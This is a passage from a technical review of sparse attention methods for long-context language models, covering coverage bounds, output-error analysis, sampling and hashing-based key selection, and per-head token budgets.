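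- If G(j) ≤ γ ln j + b at every rank, with γ < 1, then K is at least ½(1−η)e^(−b) n^(1−γ), which grows with n.

The constant b allows for some departure from an exact logarithm. If the gap is exactly γ ln j, doubling a token's rank multiplies its weight by 2^(−γ). There are twice as many tokens ranked 2,001 to 4,000 as ranked 1,001 to 2,000, so the later group's total mass is 2^(1−γ) times that of the earlier one. This factor equals 1 when γ = 1, which is why that value is the dividing line. With γ = 2, each successive group, twice the size of the last, holds half as much mass, and the tail soon becomes negligible. With γ = ½, each group holds about 1.4 times as much as the one before, so most of the mass is far down the ranking.

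| Weight of the j-th token, in proportion to | γ | Tokens for 90% of the mass, n = 1,000 | Tokens for 90% of the mass, n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/j² | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 1/j | 1 | 473 | about 29,800 |
| 1/√j | ½ | 814 | about 81,000 |

For weights proportional to 1/j², the theorem guarantees that ten tokens are enough, close to the true figure of six. For weights proportional to 1/√j, its bound is much looser, guaranteeing only that a head needs at least 142 tokens from a context of 100,000, when the true figure is about 81,000. The bound has to be this low because it also covers heads where many tokens tie for the top score and together hold most of the mass.

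In the borderline case, 1/j, the number of tokens a head needs rises with context length, but their share of the context falls. The layer-24 head in Qwen3-Coder behaved more like this case than like the other two, as its share fell from 42% to 30% when the context grew from 32K to 128K tokens.

The condition has to hold at every rank, which limits what we can learn from a short text. This helps explain why Yang and Li's curve, fitted at 4,000 tokens, missed the budget at 128,000 tokens by a factor of more than 1.5. In five of six models, the curve had fitted the gaps in the short contexts better than it fitted the same gaps after Yang and Li shuffled them.

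A context of 4,000 tokens has no token ranked 4,001st or lower, so about 97% of the ranks in a context 32 times as long were unobserved. Extrapolating that far also magnifies small errors. If a budget grows as a power of the context length, an error of 0.12 in the exponent makes the estimated budget wrong by a factor of 1.5 over a 32-fold increase.

### Why small differences in score spread matter

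Now suppose that the scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the spread. As the context grows, the share of tokens needed for 90% coverage approaches

Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.9) − σ) = Φ(1.28 − σ)

where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The formula follows from a convenient property of the bell curve. Weighting each score by its exponential moves the curve up by σ² without changing its width, so the attention mass is centred σ standard deviations above the average token. Covering 90% of the mass means keeping every token down to 1.28 standard deviations below that centre.

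| Score spread σ | Share of context for 90% coverage | Tokens out of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 61,000 |
| 2 | 24% | 24,000 |
| 3 | 4% | 4,300 |

Tripling the spread of a head's scores cuts the number of tokens it needs by a factor of 14. Making the head's query vector three times as long would have this effect, because it multiplies every score by three and leaves the ranking unchanged. Two heads could therefore rank the tokens identically and still need very different numbers of them. The same head could also need very different numbers of tokens for two query vectors that differ only in length.

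Tzachristas, Deng and colleagues (2025) derived the same formula in *A Mathematical Theory of Top-k Sparse Attention via Total Variation Distance* and checked it on sets of 10,000 simulated scores, with a target of 99% coverage. At a spread of 1, the formula and the simulation both gave 9,077 tokens. At a spread of 3, the formula gave 2,503 and the simulation 2,585. The formula's figure is lower, probably because it includes very high scores that a sample of this size rarely contains.

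With a fixed spread, the budget grows in proportion to the context. Yang and Li also show that a longer context can't widen the spread indefinitely, because the model's matrices are fixed and its token vectors have limited length. So if a head needs only a few dozen tokens at every length, its scores must be distributed differently, with a few far above the rest. For one token to get 90% of the attention when the scores of 100,000 others have a spread of 1, it has to score about 14.2 above their average. A context ten times as long raises that by 2.3.

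### From missing mass to output error

Let p be the coverage of the kept tokens, and let o_kept and o_dropped be the weighted average values of the kept and dropped tokens. The exact output is a mixture of the two:

o = p · o_kept + (1−p) · o_dropped

After dropping tokens and rescaling, the head returns o_kept. Its error is therefore

o_kept − o = (1−p)(o_kept − o_dropped)

The error equals the missing mass, 1−p, times the gap between the average values of the kept and dropped tokens, as in the eight-token example. If no value vector is longer than V, the error is at most 2V(1−p), but it can be far smaller. Suppose the kept tokens hold half the mass and have an average value of 4, while the dropped tokens have values of 1 and 7 with equal weight. The dropped values also average 4, so the error is zero even though half the mass is missing. If the dropped values were all 7, the exact output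 would be 5.5 and the error would be 1.5.

Cancellation can also increase the relative error, because it shortens the exact output. In Llama-3.1-8B with contexts of 16,000 tokens, Li (2026) found in *Certified Sparse Attention via Perturbed Retrieval* that the typical value vector was 3.6 times as long as the output in the median case. Tzachristas and colleagues prove that the error is at most √((1−p)/p) times the weighted standard deviation of the values. At 90% coverage (p = 0.9), that factor is one third. Together, these results bound the error in the median case at about 1.15 times the length of the output. Most errors should be well below this bound, but 90% coverage alone can't rule out a badly wrong output.

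One vector, the weighted sum of the dropped values, would correct the error exactly. This vector can't be computed when tokens are deleted from the KV cache, because it depends on how later queries will weight them. CertKV, Yang and Li's compression method, estimates it in advance. For each key-value head, it replaces the deleted tokens with one synthetic token made from their average key and value, weighted by the attention they received near the end of the prompt. It also gives a larger budget to heads whose deleted tokens have more attention mass or more varied values. The synthetic tokens count towards the budget.

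On 40 government reports, dividing the budget unevenly in this way lowered the relative output error from 0.405 to 0.395. The synthetic token was slightly worse than keeping one more real token. Across nine settings of LongBench-v2, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, CertKV ranked in the top two of five compression methods seven times, but only one of 36 pairwise comparisons was statistically decisive. The correction is exact when the query is known, but most of its benefit seems to disappear when a method has to predict the query.

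### When dropping the tail helps

So far the exact output has been the target, but a different output may work better for a retrieval task. Suppose one relevant token scores 8 above the average of 100,000 irrelevant ones, whose scores have a spread of 1. It ranks first, but there are so many others that exact attention gives it only 1.8% of the mass. If the head keeps just the top 100 tokens and rescales, the relevant token's share rises to about 50%.

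If the ideal output is that token's value, dropping the tail removes noise and brings the actual output much closer. If the ideal output is the average over the whole context, as in counting words, exact attention is nearly right, while truncated attention gives half its weight to one token. In this example, truncation is better when the ideal output gives the relevant token more than about 26% of the weight, halfway between 1.8% and 50%. Yang and Li prove a general version of this result for long contexts.

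Their evidence from real tasks is much weaker. They estimated how much weight the relevant token should get in each retrieval and aggregation task, but the estimate didn't predict whether exact or top-k attention would do better. One possible reason is that later layers were trained on exact attention and may already pick out a faint signal from a steady background, so removing the background would help little.

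The harm to aggregation is easier to show. Li gave an oracle and a sampling method the same number of tokens and tested both on RULER's common-word extraction at 32,000 tokens. With Qwen3-8B, full attention and sampling both scored 86.0, while the oracle scored 44.4. With Qwen2.5-7B, full attention scored 74.8, sampling 74.4 and the oracle 34.4. The oracle matched full attention on the study's other tasks.

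### Setting a budget by sampling

Sampling works well here because a head can estimate the average of many similar tokens without reading most of them. Desai and colleagues use this in vAttention, which always reads the sink, the recent tokens and the top tokens chosen by a selector, then samples b of the remaining m tokens uniformly at random. It counts each sampled token m/b times so that the sample represents all m.

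The central limit theorem, which describes how averages of large samples vary, provides the sample size. Let D be the sum of the exponentiated scores of all tokens, which is the denominator of the softmax, and let s be the standard deviation of the exponentiated scores in the tail. To estimate D with a relative error of at most ε, the method needs

b ≥ (z · m · s / (εD))²

where z is 1.96 for a failure probability of 5%. A similar formula covers the numerator, the weighted sum of the values. Together they give a guarantee for the head's output, that its relative error exceeds ε with a probability of at most δ. The user chooses both numbers.

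Suppose 100,000 tokens have normally distributed scores. At a spread of 1, estimating the denominator to within 10% takes a random sample of about 660 tokens, while covering 90% of the attention weight takes 61,000. At a spread of 2, random sampling alone needs about 20,600 tokens, because a few very heavy tokens make s large. If the top 1,000 tokens are read exactly, a sample of about 830 from the rest is enough. This is why vAttention combines exact reading of the top tokens with random sampling of the rest.

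Sampling can also give an estimate that is right on average, whereas top-k truncation is biased, as *Stochastic Sparse Attention for Memory-Bound Inference* (2026) points out. Desai and colleagues illustrate why this could matter with a simple model in which each layer adds an error of the same size. Over 32 layers, errors in the same direction add up to 32 times one error, while errors in random directions typically add up to only about 5.7 times. Real errors may not add up this way, because later layers can shrink or amplify them.

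Adding sampling to a learned selector raised Llama-3.1-8B's average score on seven difficult RULER tasks from 81.9 to 86.6 when the model read 10% of the tokens, compared with 88.7 for full attention. The benefit depends on the model. In a wider comparison, Qwen3-30B-A3B reading 2% of the tokens scored 90.6 with exact top-k and 90.9 with vAttention, compared with 91.0 for full attention. Exact top-k was already so close to full attention that sampling had almost nothing to improve.

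### What the guarantee leaves out

vAttention's guarantee relies on an approximation that can fail. The method doesn't know s or D, so it estimates them from a small preliminary sample, typically a few percent of the tail. Suppose the selector misses one token that holds 30% of the mass. A preliminary sample of 2.5% will miss it too, 97.5% of the time. The tail then looks uniform, and the method chooses a sample that is far too small.

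Desai and colleagues compared their rule with Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any sample size but required 2.8 times as many samples. Li tested a rule based on the central limit theorem in a different sampler. In some heads, the rule missed the error target on up to 30% of queries.

Even when the guarantee holds, it applies to one head at a time. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 query heads, so a failure probability of 5% allows about 51 of them to exceed the tolerance at each generated token. Desai and colleagues say it is mathematically difficult to control the error in a whole layer or in the model's behaviour, but they found that ε correlated strongly with the average error in a layer's output.

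*OpenAttention* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) split the token budget equally between a selector's top tokens and a random sample in two heads of Llama-3.1-8B. When the budget was 5% of the context or less, this gave a larger error than using the selector alone. If a small sample happens to include a heavy token that the selector missed, the method may count that token 50 times.

Yu and colleagues replaced the tail with one averaged token, counted once for each token it replaced. With a practical selector, this gave a lower error than sampling at every budget they tried. But averaging underestimates the tail's mass, because the exponential of an average score is smaller than the average of the exponentials. For normally distributed scores, the averaged token captures 61% of the tail's mass at a standard deviation of 1 but only 14% at a standard deviation of 2. Their full method therefore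 groups tokens with similar scores and averages each group separately. It scored 86.3 on the difficult RULER tasks while reading 1% of the context, compared with 87.0 for full attention.

Li's method offers a stricter guarantee by making a token's chance of selection proportional to its weight. It adds a random number to every score and reads the tokens whose new scores exceed a threshold, so the heaviest tokens are certain to be included. It then lowers the threshold until a finite-sample bound on the error meets the target. No error exceeded its target in 120 test configurations. When the context grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, the average number of tokens read rose only from 443 to 601.

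The method still has to scan a compressed copy of every key, and it reads 1.8 to 3.5 times as many tokens as a rule based on the central limit theorem. It measures error against the typical length of the values, and in the median case a 10% tolerance on that scale allows an error of 36% of the output. The strongest methods without a certificate did equally well on the tasks when they read about as much data from memory, so Li's experiments don't show that the stricter guarantee improves a model's answers.

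### Assumptions that real heads may break

An attention sink makes the normal-distribution formula inaccurate because it adds coverage that the formula doesn't account for. If the sink holds 80% of the mass and the other scores have a spread of 1, reaching 90% coverage requires only half of the remaining mass. That takes 16% of the tokens, compared with 61% without a sink.

The other scores may not be normally distributed either. In BERT, Tzachristas and colleagues found heavier tails than the formula assumes. Yang and Li found that in three trained language models, the token vectors used to compute the scores also had heavier tails than a normal distribution and varied mainly along a small fraction of their dimensions. The formula also assumes that scores are independent, but neighbouring words often concern the same subject and are likely to have similar scores. The coverage theorem needs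 none of these assumptions, but it requires a condition to hold at every rank, and software can check that condition only by computing all the scores it was meant to skip.

The result about retrieval and aggregation assumes that the values of irrelevant tokens are unrelated to their scores. In a trained head, a token's value and score both depend on the same token vector, so tokens that nearly match the query may also have similar values. In a multi-key needle test, for example, the top-k tokens could include many look-alikes with wrong answers, which could reinforce a mistake instead of removing noise.

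All of these theorems also take the query as given. But an approximation that changes one layer's output changes the queries, keys and values in every later layer. Yang and Li say that bounding how such errors pass through a whole transformer block is an open problem.

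## Why hashing finds the right tokens in some heads and not in others

Approximating a head that needs only a few tokens takes little compute if a selector can find those tokens without reading every key. The coverage theorem concerns how many tokens a head needs, not how easily a selector can find them. Locality-sensitive hashing (LSH) is useful for studying how easily they can be found because, in its simplest form, the chance of finding a key depends only on the angle between the key and the query.

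### Match probabilities

Sign-based hashing, also known as SimHash, picks a random direction and records whether a vector's dot product with it is positive or negative. That gives one bit. The random direction defines a plane through the origin, and the bit records which side of the plane the vector is on. Two vectors get different bits only if the plane passes between them. If the angle between them is θ, this happens with probability θ/π, so their bits match with probability

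p = 1 − θ/π

Vectors that point the same way always match, and vectors at right angles match half the time.

One bit separates keys too weakly, so the software combines K bits into a code and files each key in a table under its code. The query finds a key only if all K bits match, which has probability p^K. This excludes most irrelevant keys but also misses many relevant ones. The software therefore builds L tables, each with its own random directions. The probability that a key matches in at least one of them is

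1 − (1 − p^K)^L

Raising K makes the selector stricter, and raising L makes it more lenient.

Reformer (2020) was an early transformer that used hashing in attention. According to *Inference-time sparse attention with asymmetric indexing* (Mazaré, Szilvasy and colleagues, 2025), Reformer compares each vector with many random directions and assigns it to the direction with the largest dot product. It then sorts the tokens by these assignments and cuts the sorted list into equal chunks, which suits GPUs but can separate similar tokens. To place a key, Reformer hashes the query of the same token instead of the key itself, so it only compares queries with queries. This makes hashing easier, but most language models learn separate queries and keys without any hashing, so the selector has to work with the resulting angles between them.

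### Two heads with identical weights

Imagine two heads that each need one key out of about 100,000. The selector uses K = 10 bits and L = 150 tables.

| Head | Key | Cosine with query | Match on one bit | Match in at least one table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Wanted | 0.6 | 70% | 99% |
| A | Others | −0.3 | 40% | 2% |
| B | Wanted | 0.1 | 53% | 24% |
| B | Others | 0 | 50% | 14% |

In head A, the selector returns about 1,700 other keys and almost always includes the wanted one. In head B, it returns about 13,600 others, or 14% of the keys, but finds the wanted key only a quarter of the time. Picking that many keys at random would find it 14% of the time, so the hash barely helps.

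The two heads can nevertheless have the same attention weights. A scaled score equals |q||k| cos θ / √d, so it depends on the lengths of the vectors as well as the angle between them. Suppose |q||k|/√d is 16.7 in head A and 150 in head B. The wanted key then scores 15 more than the others in both heads and gets about 97% of the attention mass. Sign-based hashing ignores length, so it can find that key easily in head A but hardly at all in head B.

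Increasing the number of tables to about 2,540 lets the selector find head B's wanted key 99% of the time, but it then also returns 92% of the other keys. Matching head A's figures would take codes of about 88 bits and more than 10²⁴ tables.

### Where queries and keys point

Real heads are even harder for hashing than head B, because most keys point away from the query. Chen and colleagues found that a head's queries usually lie in one narrow cone and its keys in another. The average key in a head pointed in much the same direction for 50 different sentences, with cosines above 0.9. The attention sink's key is the exception. It pointed in almost exactly the same direction whatever the first token was, and its cosine with the average key was between −0.9 and −0.8, so queries point towards it.

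Mazaré and colleagues saw the same separation in a layer-17 head of a Llama 3 model, where the dot products between queries and keys were almost always negative. If a key has a cosine of −0.8 with the query, the ten-bit hash with 150 tables finds it about twice in 100,000 attempts.

Centring the keys, which means subtracting their average from each one, largely removes this obstacle. It shifts all of a query's scores by the same amount, so the softmax weights don't change, but the angles between the query and the keys do. Suppose most keys have a component of −4 along the query's direction, while the wanted key has −2. Each key also has a part of length 3 in other directions, and these parts average out to zero. The cosine with the query is −0.8 for most keys and −0.55 for the wanted key, and the hash finds the wanted key about 0.1% of the time. After centring, the components are 0 and 2,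 the wanted key's cosine is 0.55, and the hash finds it 97% of the time.

When Chen and colleagues left out centring, a query retrieved fewer than 0.1% of the keys, and accuracy on needle tests fell almost to zero.

Hashing still works poorly in some heads after centring. If the part of each key in other directions has length 30 instead of 3, the wanted key's cosine after centring is only 0.07. The hash then finds it 20% of the time, compared with 14% for the other keys. How well hashing works depends on how large the wanted key's difference along the query's direction is relative to everything else in the key. In models with grouped-query attention, several query heads share each key, so it plausibly contains a lot that is irrelevant to any one of them.

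Key length is another possible source of error, since a long key can have a larger dot product with the query than a shorter key at a smaller angle to it. Adding one coordinate to each key can make all the keys equally long without changing any dot product, so that the angles rank the keys in the same order as their dot products. Chen and colleagues tried this and left it out because it did not improve accuracy.

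Some heads spread their attention over many keys, so a hash can't single out a few that matter. In Chen and colleagues' long-tailed examples, the top 20% of tokens held only 70% to 80% of the attention mass. Missing any one key also matters less in such a head. The hardest heads for hashing are those like head B, where one key is decisive but its angle to the query doesn't stand out.

### Correcting for the chance of selection

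MagicPIG, the method that Chen and colleagues built on these observations, uses the hash to draw a random sample instead of a ranked list. If sᵢ is a key's scaled score, uᵢ its chance of selection and S the set of selected keys, the estimated output is

o ≈ Σ_{i in S} (exp(sᵢ)/uᵢ) vᵢ / Σ_{i in S} (exp(sᵢ)/uᵢ)

Dividing each selected key's weight by its selection probability uᵢ makes that key also represent similar keys that the hash missed. Suppose one key has exp(s) = 100, a value of 10 and a 90% chance of selection. Another 1,000 keys each have exp(s) = 1, a value of 2 and a 2% chance. The exact output is 2.73. A typical sample contains the heavy key and 20 light ones, and their ordinary weighted average is 8.67. Top-k selection with a budget of 21 would also give 8.67. Dividing by uᵢ counts each light key 50 times and the heavy key about 1.1 times, which gives an estimate of 2.80.

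The correction needs the value of uᵢ, which the formulas above supply from the angle. MagicPIG selects a key only if it matches in at least two tables, because Chen and colleagues found this much more accurate than requiring one match. The chance of selection is then

uᵢ = 1 − (1 − p^K)^L − L p^K (1 − p^K)^(L−1)

In head A, this stricter rule finds the wanted key 94% of the time and returns about 14 of the 100,000 others. In head B, it finds the wanted key 3% of the time and returns about 1,000 of the others.

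Sampling works best if each key's chance of selection is close to its attention weight. Chen and colleagues tested an ideal version that computes the exact weights, draws tokens in proportion to them and averages their values. At a context length of 16,000, its error was up to four times smaller than that of top-k selection. The number of different tokens it draws also adapts to the head. If the largest weight is 0.9, 1,000 draws land on at most 101 different tokens on average, because about 900 of them hit the same one. In a flat head, where a larger sample is useful, the same 1,000 draws land on far more tokens.

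On RULER's two word-extraction tasks, the practical version outscored exact top-k attention by up to 3 points on one and up to 8 on the other. *Training-Free Hashing-Based Attention via Binary Principal Components* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) later compared MagicPIG with exact top-k and with its own method, BinaryPC, which uses hashes to rank keys. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B at 8,000 tokens. Top-k and BinaryPC read 2% of the tokens, and MagicPIG read roughly 2% to 3%.

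| Method | Common-word extraction | Hardest multi-key needle task |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 96.3 | 100 |
| Exact top-k | 75.4 | 100 |
| BinaryPC | 75.3 | 100 |
| MagicPIG | 94.1 | 93 |

BinaryPC matches exact top-k on both tasks, including word extraction, where exact top-k does badly. So a better hash doesn't help there if the method still discards every token outside the top k. MagicPIG does much better on word extraction but misses some needles.

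Joshi and colleagues found a more extreme version of this contrast at 32,000 tokens. They applied each approximation in every layer of the model, including while it read the question. Chen and colleagues had kept two layers exact and used MagicPIG only while the model generated the answer. With a tenth of the tokens, MagicPIG scored 92.0 on frequent-word extraction, close to full attention's 93.3. On the hardest multi-key task, MagicPIG scored 0 and full attention scored 100.

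We would expect this if some heads resemble head B. The correction makes the sums right on average over many random hashes, but the wanted key is missing from the sample 97% of the time. In the remaining 3%, the method counts it about 32 times. An estimate that is right on average is useful when many similar keys contribute to the output, but not when the output depends on one key that the hash rarely finds.

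### Comparing hashes with partitions in single heads

A random hash's directions don't depend on where a head's keys lie. The main alternative is to divide the keys into clusters of similar vectors and read only a few clusters per query. Mazaré and colleagues compared the two approaches in four heads they considered representative, plotting the error in each head's output against the share of keys read.

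The hashing schemes from Reformer and a later method, KDEformer, did no better than picking keys at random, and sometimes did slightly worse. MagicPIG's multi-table hashing did better, and ordinary clustering did much better still. Reformer and KDEformer were at some disadvantage because they are designed for processing a whole text at once, not for generating one token at a time. The comparison covered only four heads, too few to estimate how many of a model's heads hashing would work poorly for.

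The two cones also cause a problem for clustering. The usual procedure sends a query to the cluster with the nearest centre, but all the centres lie far from the queries. With 1,024 clusters, a few received up to 10% of the queries each, whereas an even split would give each about 0.1%. Mazaré and colleagues therefore trained a small network for each head to predict from the query which clusters hold the most attention mass. Training took about 25 minutes per head on one GPU, so even one network per key-value head would take about 100 GPU-hours for Llama-3.1-8B.

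They also clustered the keys before applying RoPE, because its rotations make similar tokens look different at different positions. On needle tests with 128,000 to 500,000 tokens, clustering the rotated keys scored 69.3, clustering the unrotated keys scored 98.7, and adding the trained network raised the score to 100. The scores on other tasks varied more.

| InfiniteBench task | Full attention | Clusters with trained network | Average share of keys read |
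|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about English texts | 29.1 | 29.7 | 3.7% |
| Finding items in lists of numbers | 30.3 | 32.6 | 47.8% |
| Retrieving the value for a given key | 21.4 | 7.4 | 21.9% |

Mazaré and colleagues trained the clusters and networks on books. Lists of numbers differ so much from books that many of their keys end up in the same few clusters, and the method reads almost half of the keys. In the last task, it reads over a fifth of the keys and still loses two thirds of the accuracy. The entries in that task look alike, so their keys may be too similar for clusters learned from books to separate.

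### Heads that depend less on the selector

Most sparse methods always read the sink and the latest tokens, so a poor hash does less harm in heads whose output comes mainly from those tokens. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how common such heads are. At each position in a text, the researchers multiplied every token's attention weight by the length of its value vector and noted which token had the largest product. They then classified each head by whether that token was most often the current token, the sink or some other token.

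In LLaMA-2-7B, about 69% to 74% of heads fell into the last group, which Mudarisov and colleagues call "Reset" heads. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, the sink was the most frequent winner in about 60% of heads. The current token dominated 6% to 17% of heads across all five models. The researchers call these "Retriever" heads, but they differ from the retrieval heads that find distant facts.

So most heads in LLaMA-2-7B draw their largest contribution from a token that a selector may have to find. This is an upper estimate of how many heads depend on the selector, because the contexts had only 1,024 tokens and the "other" token could be a recent one that a sliding window would include. The classification gives an idea of which heads need a hash, but it doesn't show where a hash would work, because it uses attention weights and values rather than the angles between queries and keys.

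In these measurements, the sink's value vector was typically 3 to 10 times shorter than the others in the same head, which were similar in length to each other. Compared with ranking tokens by weight alone, a selector that ranks them by weight multiplied by value length therefore mainly lowers the rank of the sink and leaves the order of the rest nearly unchanged.

### Heads that behave like hashes

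Some heads resemble a locality-sensitive hash. In *The Anxiety of Influence*, Balogh (2026) studied heads in GPT-2 small that attend strongly from a repeated token to its first occurrence, apparently detecting whether the token has appeared before. Balogh replaced the later token with others whose input vectors had progressively lower cosine similarity to the earlier token's, and measured how often the head's attention weight still exceeded 0.1.

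| Head in GPT-2 small | Attention at cosine 0.9, relative to an exact repeat | False positives at cosine 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0, head 5 | 17% | 37% |
| Layer 0, head 1 | 44% | 58% |
| Layer 1, head 11 | 50% | 85% |

We can convert the middle column into hash code lengths. At a cosine of 0.9, one bit matches with a probability of 0.856, so a code of about 11 bits matches 17% of the time. The other two heads correspond to codes of about 5 bits. A single code length for the whole model may therefore be too short for some heads and too long for others. Chen and colleagues chose K and L for the whole model, and note that small changes in K greatly change how many keys a query retrieves.

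The comparison is limited because the cosines are between input vectors, not between queries and keys. Balogh considers the two nearly equivalent in layer 0 but less so in later layers. GPT-2 small is also tiny by current standards. The three heads are duplicate-token heads already known from earlier work, so the new information is mainly how precisely they match.

Balogh compared the heads to Bloom filters, compact data structures that test whether an item belongs to a set and give more false positives as the set grows. For the layer-1 head, the false-positive rate rose from 63% with five different tokens in the context to 97% with 20 and 100% with 50 or more. The standard Bloom filter formula fits this curve almost perfectly, but three of the five measured points are at 100%, so the fit is weak evidence. The two layer-0 heads stayed at or below 4% even with 180 different tokens, which a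 Bloom filter of comparable size could not do.

Balogh also ruled out a fourth candidate head with a control experiment. The head's error rate had seemed to rise with the number of different tokens. But with the length of the text held constant, the head responded to every new token, whether the text contained five different tokens or 180, because it was attending to everything that came before.

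### Keeping more detail about the query

A hard match doesn't record how close a miss was. Suppose a query lies almost on one of the random planes, and a key lies just on the other side. The two vectors may be very similar, but that one differing bit prevents them from matching in the whole table.

SOCKET, proposed by Joshi and colleagues, still assigns each key a single code but spreads the query over all the codes in proportion to how well each fits. A key's score is the query's share on that key's code, summed over the tables. SOCKET multiplies this score by the length of the key's value vector, keeps the keys with the highest results and computes exact attention on them. With 128-dimensional heads and a temperature of 0.4, the best setting in one set of tests, a mismatch in one bit lowers a key's score in that table by at most 36%. The reduction is almost zero if the query is close to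 that bit's plane.

Joshi and colleagues report that SOCKET averages 85.1 on difficult RULER tasks, while hard matching averages 10.0 with the same 60 tables, ten-bit codes and memory. This greatly exaggerates the benefit of soft scores, because long codes are a poor choice for hard matching. With the same 600 bits per key split into 300 tables of two bits each, hard matching scored 84.0.

The expected number of matches explains the recovery. With 60 tables of ten bits, a key whose cosine with the query is 0.3 matches in 0.34 tables on average, and a key whose cosine is 0 matches in 0.06, so nearly all keys tie at zero matches. With 300 tables of two bits, the averages are 107 and 75. That difference is much larger than the typical random fluctuation of about 7.5, so the number of matches can be used to rank the keys.

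In the separate experiments where Joshi and colleagues varied SOCKET's settings, its best average on the same five tasks was 83.3, slightly below the 84.0 for hard matching. The two are therefore about equally accurate at an equal number of bits. SOCKET's advantage is in memory and speed, since hard matching with 300 tables took 2.8 times as much memory and 2.65 times as long. This advantage may depend partly on the software. The measured memory is consistent with about 8 MB per table, whether the codes have two bits or ten, so packing the short codes more tightly might remove much of the memory difference.

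Graded scores help most in heads where the wanted key stands out moderately. In head B, the wanted key would match in about 85 of the 300 two-bit tables, while each other key would match in 75 on average. That difference is only 1.3 times the typical fluctuation in a key's match count, so around 9,000 of the 100,000 other keys would still rank higher.

### Fitting the hash to the keys

Choosing a hash's directions to suit the data can also improve it. HashAttention (2025) trains a mapping that gives matching queries and keys similar codes. Joshi and colleagues tested a 128-bit version on LongBench, a collection of long-text tasks, with Llama-3.1-8B reading a tenth of the tokens. HashAttention scored 45.2, compared with 41.5 for MagicPIG, 49.0 for SOCKET and 49.1 for full attention. SOCKET uses random directions, but it used 400 bits per key in this test, so its higher score doesn't show that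 random directions are better than trained ones at equal memory.

Spotlight (2025) trains a small neural network to produce the hash codes, with an objective that rewards correct ranking. According to Yu and colleagues, training takes about eight hours on 8,192 samples, even for contexts of 8,000 tokens, and must be repeated for each new model.

BinaryPC avoids this training by calculating the directions from the keys. It starts with a random direction and gives each key a bit according to the sign of its dot product with that direction. It then calculates the single vector that best approximates all the keys when each key's bit sets the vector's sign. It subtracts this approximation from the keys and repeats the procedure on the remainder until each key has 64 bits. This produces a set of binary codes H and a matrix P whose product HP approximately equals the keys K.

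This procedure deals with the cones automatically. If all the keys fall on the same side of the first plane, the best-fitting vector is simply the average key, up to its sign. Subtracting it centres the keys, at a cost of one bit. BinaryPC also keeps the query as a list of 8-bit numbers instead of reducing it to signs. If h is a key's code, then

q · k ≈ q · (hP) = (qPᵀ) · h

SOCKET similarly keeps more detail about the query than about the keys. This adds little overhead because each head has only one new query at a time but many thousands of stored keys.

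The method can calculate P from the current text or, in a calibrated version, in advance from 180 sample texts. Yu and colleagues compared both versions with other hashes on Llama-3-8B.

| Method | Bits per key | Three short-context tasks | LongBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | – | 64.9 | 30.6 |
| MagicPIG, random directions | over 1,000 | 56.5 | 29.8 |
| Spotlight, trained network | 128 | 59.0 | 30.3 |
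| BinaryPC, current text | 64 | 59.3 | 30.2 |
| BinaryPC, calibrated | 64 | 63.8 | 30.4 |

The LongBench scores are too close together for us to conclude much about the hashes. On the short tasks, most of the calibrated version's advantage comes from school mathematics problems, where it scored 52.0, the other hashes 40 to 43, and full attention 54.5. Still, 64 well-chosen bits did at least as well as more than 1,000 random ones, which suggests that many random bits are wasted on directions in which these heads' keys don't differ.

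A fitted hash can fail on keys that are unlike the rest. Yu and colleagues found that BinaryPC's accuracy on hidden passkeys was only 64% when it calculated P from the current text, because the passkey was so unlike the surrounding text that the 64 bits described its key poorly. Such keys can be identified in advance by their large approximation errors, and setting aside 2% of the budget for the tokens with the largest errors raised accuracy to 99%. The calibrated version reached 99% without this step.

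### What model-wide averages can hide

Most of these results are averages over a whole model. BinaryPC's outputs had an average cosine similarity of 0.98 with the exact attention outputs at 8,000 tokens, compared with 0.94 for MagicPIG. Mazaré and colleagues report that a query reads 4% of the keys, averaged over all heads. Joshi and colleagues tested how well SOCKET ranks keys, but only in the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B.

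Such averages can hide failures in individual heads. A selector that finds 95% of the important tokens on average in a model with 1,024 heads might find 95% in every head, or all of them in 973 heads and none in the other 51. Wu and colleagues cut needle scores to less than half by masking about that many retrieval heads, so if the 51 missed heads are retrieval heads, the selector could be bad at finding facts despite its high average.

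Some evidence suggests that hashing fails more in some layers than in others. When Joshi and colleagues let MagicPIG use exact attention in two of the 32 layers and made the others sparser to compensate, its average on five RULER tasks rose from 55.1 to 72.1 at a fifth of the tokens. This gain doesn't prove that the heads in those two layers are especially hard to hash, since an error in the first layer affects every layer after it. Mazaré and colleagues also use exact attention in the first layer, where all the heads spread their weight more evenly. In the other layers, the top 256 of 100,000 tokens held most of the weight in most heads, even excluding the sink and the latest 2,047 tokens.

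A more direct test would measure what share of the needed tokens a hash finds in each head, then check whether the heads where it finds the smallest share are also the ones whose removal does the most damage. Measuring error in single heads isn't enough, because Mazaré and colleagues found that changes that worked well in one head often failed to improve the whole model's answers.

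## Comparisons of equal and head-by-head budgets

Since heads differ greatly in how many tokens they need, an obvious improvement is to move tokens from the heads that need few to those that need many. A fair test has to keep the total number of tokens read the same, because most approximations improve when they read more. For example, RTPurbo, the sparse method that Zhou and colleagues built from their measurements of Qwen3-Coder, scored 89.1 on the mathematics part of MMLU-Pro with a selector that compares only four numbers per token, and 88.2 with a better selector that compares 16. The four-number selector ranked tokens badly, so the top-p rule kept more of them, which raised the score.

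Methods that treat heads differently became common in 2024. DuoAttention and RazorAttention keep the full KV cache only for retrieval heads, and keep just the attention sink and recent tokens for the others. Ada-KV and HeadKV give every head its own budget. According to *ChampionKV* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), Ada-KV sets the budgets for each input from the attention weights, while HeadKV sets them in advance from estimates of each head's importance for retrieval and reasoning. The two methods can give the same head different budgets, because a head may need thousands of tokens and still contribute little to the answer.

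### Dividing eight tokens between two heads

To see how such a rule works, suppose the peaked and flat heads from the eight-token example may read eight tokens between them. An equal split gives each head four.

Ada-KV puts the 16 weights from both heads into one list and keeps the eight largest. These are 0.75 and 0.19 from the peaked head, and 0.15, 0.14, 0.13 and three weights of 0.12 from the flat head. The peaked head therefore gets two tokens and the flat head six. No other split of eight tokens retains more total attention mass, because every weight left out is smaller than every weight kept.

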